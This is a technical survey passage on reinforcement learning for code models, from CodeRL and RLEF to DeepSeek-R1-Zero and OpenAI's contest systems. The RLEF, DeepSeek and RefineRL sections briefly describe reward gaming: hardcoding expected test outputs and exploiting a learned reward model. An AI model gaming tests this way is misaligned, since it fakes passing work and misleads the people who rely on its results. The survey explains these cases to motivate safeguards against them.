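AlphaCode's training never rewarded the model for writing a program that passed. In July 2022, five months after AlphaCode appeared, a team at Salesforce Research published *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which did reward passing programs. *CodeRL* started from CodeT5, a code model with 770 million parameters, and used APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, half for training and half for testing. The problems range from introductory exercises to contest problems and have about 21 tests each.

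### CodeRL's reward and its critic

CodeT5 solved only about 2% of the APPS test problems with one attempt, so a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing would almost always have been 0. Le and colleagues therefore gave different scores to different kinds of failure. A program received −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. They then subtracted the score of a baseline program, which the model wrote by taking the most likely token at every step.

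Suppose the baseline program for Backspace crashes, and the model then samples the buggy program, which runs but fails a test. The buggy program's advantage is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. Training therefore makes that program more likely even though it is wrong, so the model can learn to write programs that run before it has written any that pass.

One score for a whole program still treats all its tokens alike. Le and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. The update for token t becomes

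(score − baseline score) × qₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where qₜ is the probability that the critic, having read the program as far as token t, gives to the outcome that actually occurred. If a program fails a test, the tokens written before the critic expects a failure have small weights and take little of the blame.

Imitation remained a large part of the training. CodeT5 first learned from human solutions for up to ten epochs (passes through the data), and the second stage gave imitation and RL equal weight. Le and colleagues also tried other second stages:

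| Second stage | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| More imitation | 1.50% | 2.26% |
| RL alone | 1.64% | 2.56% |
| Imitation, with the model's own programs all treated as correct | 1.76% | 2.66% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.20% | 3.10% |

Only the combination improved on the starting point. It also beat the version that treated all the model's programs as correct, which suggests that the test results helped, not just the extra programs. But pass@1 on the 5,000 test problems rose only from 2% (100 solved) to 2.2% (110 solved), a difference that could easily be chance. When Le and colleagues removed the critic and weighted all tokens equally, pass@1 was 1.62%, below the starting point.

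Better pretraining contributed more. Le and colleagues pretrained CodeT5 on ten times as much Python code and added next-token prediction to its pretraining tasks, which raised pass@1 from 1.30% to 2.00% when the only further training was imitation.

CodeRL's best-known results, 2.69% at pass@1 and 20.98% at pass@1000, also use critic sampling, a procedure applied at answer time. The system runs its programs on the public tests. If some pass, the critic picks a promising opening section of each passing program, and the model rewrites the rest. If all fail, a separate repair model tries to correct the most promising program, given its type of error. Critic sampling raised pass@1000 from 17.78% to 20.98% without changing the main model.

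In one APPS problem, the program must find the greatest common divisor of the factorials of a and b. The imitation model's program found the greatest common divisor of a and b instead of their factorials. The RL-trained model's program computed both factorials, which is correct but too slow for large numbers. After critic sampling, the program computed only the factorial of the smaller number, which is the answer, and passed all the hidden tests.

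### PPOCoder and RLTF

Two systems from 2023 modified this recipe, both with CodeT5. PPOCoder, described in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023), drops the imitation loss during RL and uses a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. It also adopts Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which RLEF later used. The reward includes points for resembling a human solution in syntax and in how values pass between variables, so the model is still partly rewarded for imitation. On APPS, PPOCoder scored 1.74% at pass@1, against 1.71% for CodeRL in the same comparison. A separate task, completing Python functions, had no tests, so the reward depended on whether the code compiled and how closely it resembled the original. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52% to 98%, while the share that matched the original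 exactly stayed at 43%.

CodeRL had collected its model's programs before RL began. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead generated new programs throughout training with the latest version of the model. It also penalized only the faulty line when an error message identified one, and gave more reward to programs that passed a larger share of the tests. Pass@1 rose from 1.30% with imitation alone to 1.45%, a gain of seven or eight problems out of 5,000. RLTF mainly removed crashes and compile errors, but many of the programs that now ran still gave wrong answers.

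Liu and colleagues also tested the published CodeRL model and measured a pass@1 of 1.30%, the same as their own imitation model. On this evidence, RL had added very little to CodeT5, which seldom wrote a passing program for the checker to reward. Liu and colleagues sampled programs at random, whereas Le and colleagues had used a search for likely programs in their ablations, so their figures are not directly comparable. The original paper also does not give the number of programs generated in each round of critic sampling, and Liu and colleagues chose five for pass@1 when they reproduced the method. A "pass@1" score with critic sampling can therefore involve several programs.

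### RLEF: three attempts and written feedback

Meta's RLEF, short for reinforcement learning with execution feedback, started with much stronger models and gave them the test results as text. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and problems from CodeContests, AlphaCode's dataset. The paper was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025.

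The model reads a problem and writes a Python program, which the system runs on the public tests. If a test fails, the system adds a message to the conversation containing the test input, the expected output and the program's output. If the program crashed or exceeded a limit, the message contains the error report or the limit it exceeded. The model then writes another program, with the whole conversation as input. The conversation ends when a program passes the public tests or after the third program, and the system runs the last program on the hidden tests.

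In one example, the program is given two numbers, l and r, and must find the largest possible remainder when a is divided by b, where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. The 70B model's first program printed 13 for l = 8 and r = 26, but the correct answer is 12. It had used half of r, rounded down, which is one too many when r is even. After seeing the expected output, the model wrote a program that tried every possible b. This gives correct answers but takes about two minutes when r is near a billion. The model was then told that execution took too long. Its third program tried only one b, the first whole number above r/2, or l if that was larger. For r = 26, b is 14 and the remainder is 12. This program passed all the tests.

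Gehring and colleagues keep the public and hidden tests separate for two reasons. First, if the tests shown in the messages also decided the reward, the model could earn it by copying the expected outputs into its next program. For example, a program could print 12 whenever it read 8 and 26, without calculating anything. Such a program may pass the public tests, but it fails the hidden ones and earns a penalty. Second, running a few tests between attempts is much faster than running the full set.

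The separation also means the model often works with little information. Half of the problems in the validation and test sets have only one public test, although a test can contain several cases. Gehring and colleagues tried giving the trained models feedback from hidden tests as well, which did not always help. On the validation problems, the 70B model improved from 37.5% to 40.4%. The 8B model improved slightly there but got worse on the test problems, from 16.0% to 14.4%.

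### RLEF's reward and PPO

A conversation receives a reward of +1 if its last program passes all the public and hidden tests, whether that program is the first attempt or the third, and −1 otherwise. Any response without valid code lowers the reward by 0.2, because in early experiments the model sometimes produced invalid code before its final response. Apart from this penalty, a success probability of p gives an expected reward of 2p − 1, so maximizing the reward also maximizes the pass rate.

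The reward also includes a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Gehring and colleagues average its log-probability ratio over a response's tokens instead of summing it, because the sum may favour short responses.

Like the simpler policy gradient, PPO needs a baseline, which it gets from a second network called the value function. This network starts from the same Llama model and learns to predict the reward from the rest of the conversation. If the conversation has a 30% chance of success, a perfect prediction is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. When the conversation succeeds, the first response has an advantage of 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4, even if its program was wrong and the third program passed. A wrong program can therefore become more likely because a successful repair followed it.

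The other main part of PPO limits how far one batch of conversations can move the model. Let q be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the earlier version that wrote it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) A ),

where clip replaces a value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end. If a token had a probability of 10% and its advantage is positive, raising the probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding a decrease once the probability reaches 8%. The limit is useful because RLEF collects 1,024 conversations and uses them in four successive updates. By the later updates, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them.

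All the tokens in a response share one advantage. When Gehring and colleagues had the value function make a separate prediction for every token, the 8B model scored 13.7% on the test problems instead of 16.0%. Weighting tokens individually had worked better in CodeRL's experiments, but those used a different kind of critic and a much weaker model.

Each training run took about 20 hours, on 288 H100 graphics processors for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model.

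### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Gehring and colleagues compared RLEF with two other ways of teaching the same models to repair their programs. In few-shot prompting, they put examples of successful conversations into the prompt and left the model unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate successful conversations. The table gives 1@3 scores on the 165 CodeContests test problems, for which the model wrote at most three programs in one conversation and submitted one.

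| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0% | 27.2% |
| RLEF | 16.0% | 40.1% |

With RLEF, the 70B model solved about 21 more problems, while fine-tuning made almost no difference. This is much stronger evidence for RL than CodeRL's ten extra problems out of 5,000.

However, the fine-tuning data contained no human solutions. Gehring and colleagues had the unchanged 70B model generate 100 conversations about each training problem and kept the 313,639 that ended in a correct program, about a quarter of the total. Both models then learned to imitate the final programs in those conversations, so the 8B model was distilled from a larger model and the 70B model learned from its own correct programs. The comparison therefore tests the learning method, but it does not show how RLEF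 would compare with fine-tuning on human solutions.

Even as a test of method, the comparison between RLEF and fine-tuning changes several things at once. RLEF learns from failures as well as successes, and its conversations come from a model that keeps improving, whereas the fine-tuning conversations all came from the original model. The number of conversations was roughly similar. RLEF used about two million to train the 70B model, and the fine-tuning data was drawn from about 1.3 million.

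Another experiment used human solutions, in a design closer to CodeRL's. Gehring and colleagues trained an 8B model by RL to solve problems in a single attempt and collected 1.48 million of its failed programs. They paired each one with a randomly chosen correct solution from CodeContests and trained a second 8B model to turn the failed program into the correct one. Together, the two models scored 12.6% on the test problems, above the 10.9% of the single-attempt model alone but below RLEF's 16.0%. A random human solution may use a completely different approach from the failed program, which makes it hard to learn repair from these pairs. The experiment does not show how well a model would learn from records of people correcting their own mistakes.

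Much of RLEF's lead over AlphaCode comes from its starting model. AlphaCode's largest version, with clustering, solved 16.4% of the test problems using 1,000 programs and ten submissions per problem. Before RLEF training, Llama 3.1 70B already solved 27.5% with three programs and one submission. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so its pretraining data may have included solutions to these 2021 problems. This affects comparisons with AlphaCode more than comparisons between versions of the same Llama model.

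### Repair compared with fresh attempts

A model can generate three programs independently or use feedback between attempts. Gehring and colleagues compared these two methods with the same number of programs, and also trained versions of both models by RL with only one attempt per problem.

| Model and training | Three independent programs | One conversation of up to three programs |
|---|---|---|
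| 8B, unchanged | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 8B, RL with one attempt | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 8B, RLEF | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| 70B, unchanged | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| 70B, RL with one attempt | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| 70B, RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before RLEF, feedback made little difference to the Llama models and slightly hurt the smaller one. The models often returned the same program even after a message pointed out its error. Gehring and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did slightly worse with feedback (24.3%) than when it wrote independent programs (25.3%).

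After RLEF, models did far better in conversations than in independent attempts. RL with one attempt improved the 70B model by 5.4 points, compared with RLEF's 12.6-point gain in conversations. The 8B model got worse at independent attempts, possibly because RLEF gives no extra reward for being right the first time.

The improvement in conversations could have come from using the feedback or just from trying something different each time. To tell these apart, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models random feedback, taken from a wrong program for an unrelated problem. The models repaired far fewer errors, and their pass@1 fell, especially when they had more attempts. Their pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeds, fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that the models use the feedback to make targeted repairs, and that without useful feedback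 they fall back on trying a variety of programs.

Even the random feedback told the model something. The conversation still ended when a program passed the real public tests, so getting another message meant that the last program had failed. The experiment therefore measures the value of the details in the message, such as the failing input and the expected output. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar placebo test on small models without further training, and it also attributes the improvement to the failing test itself, not just to a second look at the problem.

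In another experiment, Gehring and colleagues removed the feedback during training and told the 8B model only to try again. It scored 10.9% on the test problems, compared with 16.0% for RLEF. This version always wrote three programs, even after one passed the public tests, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole difference.

The ability to repair programs also carried over to other settings. The 70B model improved from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+, two sets of simpler Python tasks with a different feedback format. Training allowed three attempts per conversation, but when the total number of generated programs was fixed, both models performed best with up to five attempts per conversation, and allowing ten brought no further benefit.

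### A smaller gain with 100 programs

With 100 programs and ten submissions per problem (10@100), RLEF raised the 70B model's score on the test problems from 50.3% to 54.5%, and the 8B model's from 24.8% to 28.7%. The 70B model's gain of 4.2 points was smaller than its 12.6-point gain at 1@3. Gehring and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that RL makes a model's outputs less varied.

The smaller gain is only weak evidence of lost variety. The gain would shrink somewhat even if no variety were lost, since better training also helped AlphaCode less as the number of samples grew. RLEF was still ahead at 100 programs, but researchers dispute whether RL keeps its advantage at much larger numbers.

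Search can also achieve a lot without RL. The unchanged 70B model solved 50.3% of the problems with 100 programs and ten submissions per problem, compared with 40.1% for the trained model with three programs and one submission. RLEF is most useful in practice when few programs or submissions are allowed.

### Later work on repair

Most later work on RL for code uses GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, according to *LEAP* (2026). Unlike PPO, GRPO needs no value function. *MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO to repair. The model writes several programs, then attempts several repairs of each one that fails. The repairs' scores help determine the failed program's reward. Suppose a program passes 20% of the tests and its two repairs pass 30% and 100%. Under the rule that worked best, the program's reward is the highest of the three scores, 1. The alternative rule averages the program's own score with the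 mean score of its repairs, which gives (0.2 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.425. The first rule rewards a program for leading to a good repair, but it may also reward one whose repair succeeded by luck.

With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to five attempts, *MURPHY* beat the best of the other methods tested by about four points on medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The comparison left out RLEF because RLEF requires a lot of compute, so it remains unclear which of the two is better.

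RLEF submits the first program that passes the public tests, even though it may still be wrong. In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have the model keep checking. After a program passes, the model is told to look for errors, for public test answers copied into the code and for a faster algorithm. The process ends after eight passing programs in a row or 16 programs in total. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 4,500 contest problems and about 4,200 repair tasks made from its own programs. The table gives results on 175 LiveCodeBench problems.

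| Training | One attempt | With repeated checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| RL on problems | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| RL on problems and repairs | 61.6% | 67.8% |

The full training and the checking procedure each added six to seven points alone, and together they added almost 13. Training on repair tasks also improved the model's first attempts, although it nearly doubled the number of training tasks. About half of the improvement from repeated checking at answer time did not require repair. The fully trained model scored 64.7% when Fu and colleagues had it write new programs until one passed the public tests.

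## DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025): reinforcement learning without human worked solutions

RLEF started from Llama models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek instead applied RL to a model that had only been pretrained. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to write long passages of reasoning before its answers, although DeepSeek gave it no examples of such reasoning. DeepSeek's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced this model and a second one, DeepSeek-R1, which did learn from some examples. *Nature* published an expanded account that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

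### What DeepSeek left out

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by imitation first and then RL. DeepSeek skipped the imitation step for R1-Zero. In the preprint, DeepSeek explains that supervised data take a long time to gather. Guo and colleagues add that human ways of reasoning may limit what a model explores, and that imitation caps its performance at the level of the human examples. They also argue, in their supplementary information, that people's written answers often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

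The argument that human solutions leave out reasoning is more convincing than the argument that they cap a model's performance, since Zhang and colleagues' chess models had already outperformed the players they imitated. A correct program for Backspace compares the strings from their last letters, but it doesn't show how its author discovered that starting from the first letters fails.

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, with no advice on how to reason. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer. In programming, a compiler and a set of tests checked the code. In their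 reinforcement learning data, Guo and colleagues list 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic questions and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a model in training can learn to exploit them. When DeepSeek later used one to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

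Unlike RLEF, R1-Zero never sees a test result. It writes one response, and the tests affect only the reward.

### One GRPO update

DeepSeek used GRPO for both models. PPO would have needed a value function about as large as the model itself, and Guo and colleagues argue that such a network works poorly for long reasoning because the model may later reverse what it has written. In their test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO on mathematics at a common default setting but came close after tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less memory and computation.

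For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in R1-Zero's case. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at Backspace and two pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages total +3.46 for the two passes and −3.46 for the six failures.

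If all eight attempts use the tags correctly, the format reward raises every score equally and the advantages stay the same. If the format reward is also 1 or 0 and one failed attempt omits the tags, that attempt's advantage drops to −1.88. The other failed attempts get −0.21, and the passing attempts get +1.46.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt. Suppose that in one of the passing attempts, the model first plans to compare the strings from the left, finds a counterexample and then switches to comparing from the right. All of this text has an advantage of +1.73, including the bad plan and the sentence that rejects it. If attempts with such corrections pass more often than others, training makes corrections more common, even though the reward doesn't measure them directly.

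Like PPO, GRPO limits each update by clipping the ratio of new to old probability to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. DeepSeek's formula uses one ratio for the whole attempt instead of one for each token. DeepSeek collects 8,192 attempts at a time and makes 16 updates with 512 attempts each.

For R1's first RL stage, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in RLEF, so a passing attempt can become 11 times as likely before the limit applies. The lower limit is −9, but a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so this limit never restricts how much less likely an update can make a failed attempt. They report that a small ε cuts off the updates for many tokens and hurts performance, while a large one can make training unstable.

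DeepSeek's KL penalty is weak too. Its coefficient β is 0.001, compared with 0.05 in RLEF, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaces the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The penalty therefore slows changes to the model but does not keep it close to V3-Base.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 graphics processors. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, excluding the pretraining of V3-Base.

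Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the advantage formula has a side effect of giving extra weight to problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. This happens because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which doubles the update when half the attempts pass but triples it when one in eight does.

### Results in programming

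The table covers DeepSeek's models from R1-Zero to R1. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are intermediate versions of R1, and DeepSeek-V3 is the conventional assistant that DeepSeek built from the same base model, V3-Base. AIME is an American mathematics contest for high-school students, and IF-Eval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions.

| Model | Training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
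|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | V3-Base, then imitation and RL | 36.2% | 1134 | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base, then RL | 50.0% | 1444 | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base, then imitation of a few thousand examples | 57.5% | 1534 | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1, then RL | 63.5% | 1687 | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base, then imitation of 800,000 examples | 64.6% | 1746 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
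| R1 | Dev3, then RL | 65.9% | 2029 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, later than V3-Base's training data. DeepSeek estimated the Codeforces ratings from ten Division 2 contests, using tests written by experts. The programming scores are averages over single attempts, whereas AlphaCode selected its submissions from many programs. By the Elo formula, V3, R1-Zero and R1 would solve Backspace, a problem rated 1500, about 11%, 42% and 95% of the time, respectively. OpenAI's o1 was rated 2061 in the same comparison.

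R1-Zero solved 98% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems, 59% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. R1 solved 100%, 83% and 34%. Guo and colleagues call the programming gains from the last stage marginal. That fits the 1.3-point rise on LiveCodeBench but not the 283-point rise in the Codeforces rating, though that rating may be noisy because it is based on ten contests.

DeepSeek's published training curves for R1-Zero cover mathematics but not programming. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the preprint, which has the same programming scores as the later paper). On MATH, a set of contest problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. DeepSeek gives no programming score for V3-Base, so V3 is the nearest baseline for judging what RL added to programming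 performance.

### Longer reasoning

During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues attribute this entirely to the model's own adaptation, but DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both the length and accuracy of responses jumped.

The longer reasoning uses more computation at answer time, but within a single attempt. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, Guo and colleagues found that R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using under 7,000 on easy problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but barely helped. Guo and colleagues explain that a model reasoning at length can go back and correct itself, whereas separate answers cannot build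 on each other.

Some of the growth in length may come from the training formula. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse divides the update for each attempt by the attempt's length. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is then penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000 tokens, so wrong answers tend to get longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing and accuracy did not fall. The formula that Guo and colleagues print does not divide by length, so it is uncertain how much of R1-Zero's growth this explains.

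DeepSeek highlighted what it called an "aha moment", when an intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and began again from the first line. Guo and colleagues counted ten reflective words, such as "verify" and "mistake", and found that their total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. Responses also grew longer during training, so the number of such words per thousand tokens may have risen much less. The sharp rise in "wait" also came around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

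### Why R1 used supervised data again

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model also followed instructions poorly, as its IF-Eval score shows. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added an imitation stage before RL. Guo and colleagues say the motive was mainly product-driven, since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts. In the preprint, they also mention avoiding an unstable start to RL.

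Most of these few thousand "cold-start" examples began as R1-Zero outputs. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept those that were readable and had correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. The examples therefore reflected human preferences about style, though much of the problem-solving came from RL.

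Dev1, which was trained to imitate these examples, scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval but 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the lower mathematics score to the small dataset. In programming, Dev1 beat R1-Zero by 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 90 rating points on Codeforces without any RL of its own, so imitation passed on much of what R1-Zero had learned through RL. One possible reason Dev1 did better is that it was trained only on successful attempts, cleaned of repetition and mixed languages.

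DeepSeek then applied RL to Dev1, with an added reward for keeping to one language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward slightly lowered programming scores. The resulting model, Dev2, generated new solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as answering factual questions and writing, and trained V3-Base on both sets to make Dev3. About 211,000 of the combined examples involved code. A final round of RL, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, turned Dev3 into R1.

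R1 outperformed R1-Zero on every programming benchmark that DeepSeek reported. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, the score rose from 12.2% to 53.3%. Some of the earlier losses remained. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% versus 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% versus 75.8%).

### RL on a smaller model compared with distillation

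DeepSeek also asked whether a smaller model should learn by RL or by imitating R1. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and another by imitation on the 800,000 examples they had used for Dev3.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 40.2% | 47.0% |
| Distillation | 57.2% | 72.6% |

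The distilled model scored 17 points higher in programming and 25.6 points higher in mathematics. It also outscored the far larger R1-Zero in programming, with a Codeforces rating of 1691. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is the better way to improve a small model, but that going beyond human ability may still need stronger base models and more RL.

The reasoning examples in this experiment came from a model that DeepSeek had trained with RL, so the experiment does not compare RL with training on human solutions. It also does not compare the full cost of the two methods, because distillation requires a teacher that someone has to train first. A company with no stronger model to copy cannot use distillation.

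Whether RL works also depends on the starting model, and not only on its size. Guo and colleagues first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions.

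### How much human data remained

The preprint describes R1-Zero as learning to reason "without any supervised data", but people still supplied contest problems, reference answers and tests. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* more carefully says that DeepSeek rewarded correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow human-selected examples of reasoning.

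Before RL began, V3-Base had also learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including an enormous amount of human writing. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, started from random play. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's training text included a large amount of worked reasoning about mathematics and code. They say this allowed the model to produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Some web pages in the training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose.

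The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment partly addresses the worry that R1-Zero learned its reasoning from other AI systems. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so the Qwen model's training data could not have included o1's output. The data could still have included solutions written by people.

Liu and colleagues tested whether V3-Base already checked its own work before any RL. They gave it 500 mathematics questions with R1-Zero's prompt and found a fair number of responses that questioned or re-examined earlier steps. On a question about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. R1-Zero checked its work more often than V3-Base, but the responses in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

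Other experiments tracked when such habits appear during training. *Logic-RL* (2025) found reflection and verification by the tenth training step, followed by a steady rise in words such as "check". *SRPO* (2025) reported little reflection early in training and a gradual increase later. Neither found a sudden change, and both results are consistent with RL strengthening a habit the model already had in a weak form.

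The most extensive evidence comes from Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, who tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers applied RL directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18, and no similar phrase replaced it. By contrast, in OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, the rate of "wait" rose from about 0.04 per thousand tokens after its main pretraining to about 4 after a further stage whose data included reasoning examples. RL then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

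None of the 18 cases started from V3-Base, but together with Liu and colleagues' findings, they suggest that RL more likely amplified R1-Zero's self-corrections than created them. They also show that RL can greatly improve accuracy without this style of reasoning.

Such improvements can also be overstated, because a base model can score badly just because the prompt doesn't suit it. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 questions, it solved none with R1-Zero's prompt and 69% when given only the question. In Kou and colleagues' experiments, RL raised the same model's score on that test from 16.9% to 76.0%, so much of the apparent gain may be ability that a different prompt would have revealed. Prompting cannot explain most of R1-Zero's progress in mathematics, because V3, which DeepSeek had already trained to answer questions properly, scored 39.2% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's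 77.9%.

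## OpenAI's contest systems (2024 to 2026): from the middle of the field to first place

DeepSeek published its reward formula, its group size and the number of problems it trained on. OpenAI has disclosed much less about its reasoning models, but it has entered them in some of the hardest programming contests. At the 2024 IOI, an OpenAI system finished in the middle of the field. In July 2026, another OpenAI system beat every finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which bring together some of the world's best contest programmers.

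The early part of this rise is the best documented, because *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares several of the company's models on the same problems. The later results come from live contests, where outside judges checked the programs but couldn't see how the models had been trained.

### Codeforces ratings from GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI simulated 12 Codeforces contests for the stronger of the site's two main divisions. The contests dated from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the models' training data. A model could make up to ten submissions per problem, the same limit Li and colleagues set for AlphaCode. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, so OpenAI credited o3 with the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed submissions.

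| System | Main change | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No training to reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | RL on reasoning | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | Further training | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | More RL on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi | Filter on public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi | Full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | More RL, no hand-built procedure | 2724 | 99.8th |

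Like DeepSeek-R1, o1 reasons at length before it answers, and OpenAI used RL to improve this reasoning. OpenAI also trained o1 to write and run code while it reasons, so unlike R1-Zero, it can check whether a program compiles and passes the public tests before it answers.

OpenAI gives the most detail about the step from o1 to o1-ioi. It resumed RL from a saved version of o1, focusing on hard programming problems, C++ and the IOI's submission format. This raised the rating by 134 points. Selecting among candidate programs at answer time then added 407 points without changing the model, and 285 of those came from discarding programs that failed the public tests.

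o3 was rated another 510 points higher. By the Elo formula, o3 would finish ahead of o1-ioi with its full selection procedure about 95% of the time.

These ratings are useful for comparing OpenAI's systems with one another, but not with systems in other papers. OpenAI rated o1 at 1673, whereas Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek rated it at 2061 using ten contests from the easier division.

### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

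At the IOI, a contestant keeps the best score for each subtask, so OpenAI treated each subtask as a separate problem. For each one, it removed the information about the other subtasks from the task statement and had the model write 10,000 programs. (Elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI gives the figure as 10,000 per task.) The system could submit only 50 programs per task.

To get inputs for comparing the programs, the model wrote generators that produce random inputs and validators that check whether an input obeys the limits of the subtask. The system collected 256 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted. It then clustered the programs by their outputs on these inputs, as AlphaCode did.

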